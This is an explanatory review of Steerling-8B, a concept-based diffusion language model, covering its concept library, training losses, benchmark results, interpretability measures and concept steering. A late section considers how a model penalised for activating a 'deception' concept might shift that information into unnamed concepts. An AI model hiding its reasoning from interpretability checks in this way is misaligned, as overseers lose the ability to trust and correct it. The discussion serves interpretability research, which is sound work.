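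Steerling is a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about, before moving on to the next block. During training, it learns to recover randomly masked tokens, so a mask comes to represent missing information. This gives an auditor a sensible baseline for measuring how much a word in the prompt mattered.

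### Labelling a trillion tokens

Nobody could label the training text by hand, so Madsen and colleagues automated the work:

1. They split a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, or chunks. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote about 10 to 15 tags for each.
2. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't belong together.
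3. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster.
4. They merged near-duplicates. With about 126 labels for tone, demographic groups and safety topics, this gave 33,732 concepts.
5. They trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to assign these concepts, and used it to label all 11 billion chunks of training text.

Mistral also rated the results on a scale where 1 means a concept is absent, 2 weakly present, 3 moderately present and 5 very strongly present. Its own tags averaged 3.62, but the annotator's labels averaged 2.94 on new text. Human raters scored a small sample of the earlier tags and concepts about 0.4 higher than Mistral did. Steerling therefore learned from labels that were usually relevant but often not central to the passage. The scores also leave out any concepts the annotator missed, which Steerling's training treats as absent.

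Mistral could have given a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers asked people to judge the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in its chunks. Nine people tried to name the concept from this list and rated how coherent the words were. The raters found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%.

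Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

Mistral's names did better than the human ones, but Mistral was given 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, while the people were given only the word list. The study is good evidence that Mistral can name clusters sensibly. But it covered only 34 concepts, 0.1% of the library, and it compared names with text, not with anything inside Steerling, so it can't show that the model's value for "pain relief" tracks pain relief.

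### From concepts to words

Steerling's backbone is a transformer with 32 layers. At each position in the text, it produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would calculate a score for every possible token directly from h. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. The second, û, comes from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

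Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which changes with the text, and an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that stays the same. The model multiplies each named concept's embedding by its activation and adds the results to get k̂. It computes û the same way from the unnamed concepts. After the last stages of training, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones contribute to these sums at each position.

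The score for a token y is then

Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ and uⱼ are activations, Kᵢ and Uⱼ are embeddings, and W_y is the model's list of output weights for that token. In an invented example, the score for "aspirin" might break down like this:

| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept "pain relief" | 0.9 × 2 | 1.8 |
| Named concept "cookery" | 0.1 × −1 | −0.1 |
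| All unnamed concepts | | 2.0 |
| Residual | | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4.2 |

The three parts always add back up to h, as Madsen and colleagues note, so in normal use dividing h doesn't change what Steerling writes. The sum is exact only because the residual makes up any difference. A researcher could divide the h of any language model this way, using random directions as "concepts", and the sum would still be exact, so whether the parts mean anything depends on training.

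### Training the concepts and the backbone together

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

1. The *language loss* measures how badly the model predicts masked tokens.
2. The *concept loss* compares the named activations with the annotator's labels.
3. The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever part of h the correct named concepts leave out.
4. The *independence loss* penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed concepts don't repeat what the named ones already contain.

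The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk rather than to single tokens. It uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One strong activation is enough to match the label, so the model can learn on its own which token expresses the concept.

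The backbone and the concepts train jointly instead of alternating as in an RFM. The language loss can therefore change what a named activation encodes, as in a joint CBM. Only the unnamed concepts get something like a separate step, because the reconstruction and independence losses adjust them without changing the backbone.

To limit leakage, the developers often replaced the model's predicted named concepts with the annotator's labels before calculating the output. They did this every time for the first 15% of the main training run, then gradually less often, reaching half the time by the middle of the run. In a test on a smaller model, reducing the rate to zero instead lowered the average rating of how well the concepts' embeddings matched their names from 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

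But a model has no labels when people use it, so it must eventually learn to work without them. In a final stage of 150 billion tokens, which they call mid-training, the developers reduced the replacement rate to zero. After that, training on the language loss could again add extra information to the named activations. This leakage is also easier because those activations are fractions rather than yes-or-no values.

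### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models. Two families were diffusion models and two were ordinary left-to-right models, and one family of each type had the module. For each of four computing budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

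In the left-to-right models, ten times as much computation lowered this loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. The figures for diffusion models were about 11% and 15%. The researchers describe the module's effect as a small, fixed offset in these rates, not a penalty that grows with scale.

The faster improvement probably doesn't mean that concepts help. The library is the same size in every model, so the concept module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling. This puts small concept models at a disadvantage that shrinks with model size. Madsen and colleagues say this probably makes the concept models' rate of improvement look better than it would be in the long run.

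The study covers three orders of magnitude of computation only if it includes Steerling, because the computation used for the smaller models differed by a factor of about 50. Steerling used 760 times as much computation as the most used for any model without concepts, and it has no comparable model without a concept module. Its loss was 2.72, compared with 2.61 predicted from the smaller models, so it gave the correct token roughly 10% less probability than expected. The results therefore support a modest increase in loss from adding concepts at small scale, but nobody has measured the increase directly at eight billion parameters.

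Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling with other models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. MMLU tests general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last column gives results for versions trained to follow instructions, on a different set of benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests | Instruction version, average of six |
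|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The researchers say that Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average. That is roughly right for the base models, whose combined average is 57.8. But the two weakest bring that average down, and Steerling is about 17% below the average of the other four. The instruction version scores about 40% lower than LLaMA 3 and LLaDA. All six comparison models came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the best current models of this size would be even further ahead.

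Differences in training, rather than the concepts, may explain much of the gap. Steerling was trained on less text than most of the models it was compared with, and on little mathematics or code. Its developers also masked too many tokens late in the main run, which they blame for a fall in its MMLU score to 29.8%, close to chance. Mid-training corrected these problems and raised the score to 46.4%. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, so diffusion alone doesn't explain the low scores. A version of Steerling trained on the same text without concepts would show how much of the gap the concepts cause.

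### How much the names explain

The main measure of readability, "concept contribution", is the total absolute size of the named and unnamed contributions to a token's score, divided by the same total with the residual included. Steerling scored 87.6% after mid-training, and its instruction version scored 89.3%.

This measure counts unnamed concepts as explained. In the aspirin example, the named concepts contribute 1.7, the unnamed ones 2.0 and the residual 0.5, so the concept contribution is 3.7 / 4.2, or 88%. The named concepts alone account for 40%. If they contributed nothing and the unnamed ones contributed 3.7, the concept contribution would still be 88%. Madsen and colleagues' tables give only the combined figure, so they don't show how much of Steerling's output its named concepts explain.

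Ignoring the signs can also hide the residual's effect. If the named concepts added 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the concept contribution would be 91%, even though the concepts would cancel out and the final score would equal the residual.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a more direct check, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The unnamed concepts were still in the model during this test, so an auditor would want to see it repeated with them removed as well.

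Training a model with no residual at all reduced accuracy much more. The test used models of about 1.5 billion parameters and measured accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the best of four endings to a passage. Accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. This result is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design with no residual in the sum and reported accuracy almost equal to that of ordinary models. The later test is more direct because it changed only the residual.

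### The other measures

Madsen and colleagues used three other measures of readability and report that all four improved with size among the smaller models. They designed the measures themselves, and two of them are losses that training directly minimises.

Steerling's concept loss was 0.002, which is close to what a predictor could achieve while ignoring the text, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. In its own test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a predictor that always gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a concept loss of about 0.0023.

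Guide Labs gives stronger evidence that the model can detect concepts, reporting an AUC of 96.2%. But with so many concepts, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the figure applies to ranking concepts within one text, about 1,300 absent concepts would, on average, rank above each concept that is present.

The independence loss, where lower is better, behaved less predictably. Two formulas fitted to the smaller models predicted 2.16 and 0.62 for Steerling, and the actual value was 1.55. The loss rose sharply late in the main training run, and instruction training raised it further, from 1.55 to 2.86. Named and unnamed concepts therefore overlap more in the instruction-trained version, which is the one people are most likely to use.

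The last measure, which training doesn't directly target, is whether a concept's embedding favours tokens that fit its name. Mistral rated this fit at 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a significant number of tokens are off-topic and 4 means minor noise. This suggests that most names are at least roughly right. But the rating covers only a concept's fixed embedding, not when the model activates the concept, and Mistral also wrote the names it was rating.

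None of the four measures detects leakage.

### What happens before the last step

The exact sum explains only how Steerling turns h into token scores. The 32 layers that compute h are as opaque as those of any other transformer. An auditor can find that "pain relief" raised the score for "aspirin", but not why the model activated "pain relief".

Ismail and colleagues partly address this by using Integrated Gradients to estimate which words in the prompt activated a concept. This can identify the word "headache" as important, but it doesn't show the steps between the word and the concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

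Most concepts in the library are topics, and a topic often supports several competing answers equally, as a red body did for the cardinal and the tanager. A list of the largest contributions may therefore show what a sentence is about but not why the model recommended one drug over another.

### Changing a concept

If the names are right, strengthening a concept should make the model write about it. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. Mistral scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two.

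| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Strengthening the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Strengthening the concept, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the model before mid-training. Strengthening a concept made the text express it more strongly than a prompt did, but the text read less well. For roughly a third of the concepts, no amount of strengthening before mid-training raised the concept's own activation.

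The developers therefore inserted four short phases of training to teach the model to respond to strengthened concepts. In these phases, they strengthened a concept and rewarded the model for activating it and for choosing suitable words. This makes the model more useful, but it weakens the test as evidence about the original concepts, because the model had been trained for it.

The method also adds the concept's embedding to h inside several of the backbone's layers, and later layers can respond in complicated ways. The exact sum predicts only the effect of changing a contribution at the last step, not the effect of these additions.

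Even a change at the last step can have side effects. When the developers subtracted the contribution of the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. They now subtract a concept's contribution only from tokens whose scores it raises.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tested control on prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. Suppressing concepts and steering the model towards a refusal reduced the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%. The company got a smaller effect by training a LLaMA model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples.

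One of the methods copies the concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes them on the response to a harmful prompt. This could work even if none of the concepts matched its name. To judge how selective the method is, an auditor would need to know how often it blocks harmless requests.

Guide Labs also uses Steerling to trace outputs to training documents that the company says shaped them. Madsen and colleagues say the method finds similar text but does not show that the text influenced the output. In one of the company's own examples, the method traced a sentence about Barack Obama's presidency to articles about Abraham Lincoln.

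### Does training only make the model look readable?

Training on concept labels could teach a network to produce the right activations while it computes its answers in some other way. The concepts would then describe the text correctly but not how the model works. Some critics therefore think developers should never train a model on the signals that auditors will use to check it.

The best reply is that Steerling's activations are part of the calculation, unlike a probe's readings. Setting "pain relief" to zero while leaving everything else in the sum unchanged lowers the score for "aspirin" by exactly 1.8. Training also randomly drops part of the residual, which pushes the model to rely more on its concepts. The labels describe the subject of a text, so the concept loss doesn't reward the model for appearing honest or harmless.

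This reply shows that the named concepts have some effect, but not that they have most of the effect. The network can still do much of its computation through the unnamed concepts, and the concept loss doesn't require the earlier layers to use named concepts at all.

The objection would become stronger if developers started rewarding or punishing particular concepts. Madsen and colleagues propose something similar for future models, with rewards based on which concepts a model uses to decide. A model punished for activating a concept called "deception" could avoid the punishment by deceiving people less, or by moving the information into an unnamed concept. The independence loss would discourage the second only to the extent that the named and unnamed concepts remained correlated.

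Madsen and colleagues also argue that a fixed library makes explanations more consistent between training runs, because every model uses the same list. But the smaller CBMs discussed earlier also shared fixed lists, and retraining still changed many of their most important concepts. Training Steerling took 320 graphics processors about three weeks, so retraining it to test this claim would be expensive.

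### Outside studies

There is still little independent evidence on Steerling. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used it to examine why a model becomes overconfident. The study gave Steerling 45 medical prompts and looked at how the model's concept contributions changed when the prompts included examples that encouraged action. The largest changes were in concepts for procedures and general reasoning, not in medical ones.

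An auditor might want this kind of clue, and it came from outside the company. But it is only a correlation between concepts and behaviour. Suppressing those concepts and measuring overconfidence again would test whether they caused the change.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also used Steerling, but argues that methods based on a model's internals can't correct its errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. However, it describes Steerling's 33,732 concepts as a medical collection, while Madsen and colleagues classify only 8% of them under medicine. A medical test may therefore have had far fewer relevant concepts available than the study assumed.
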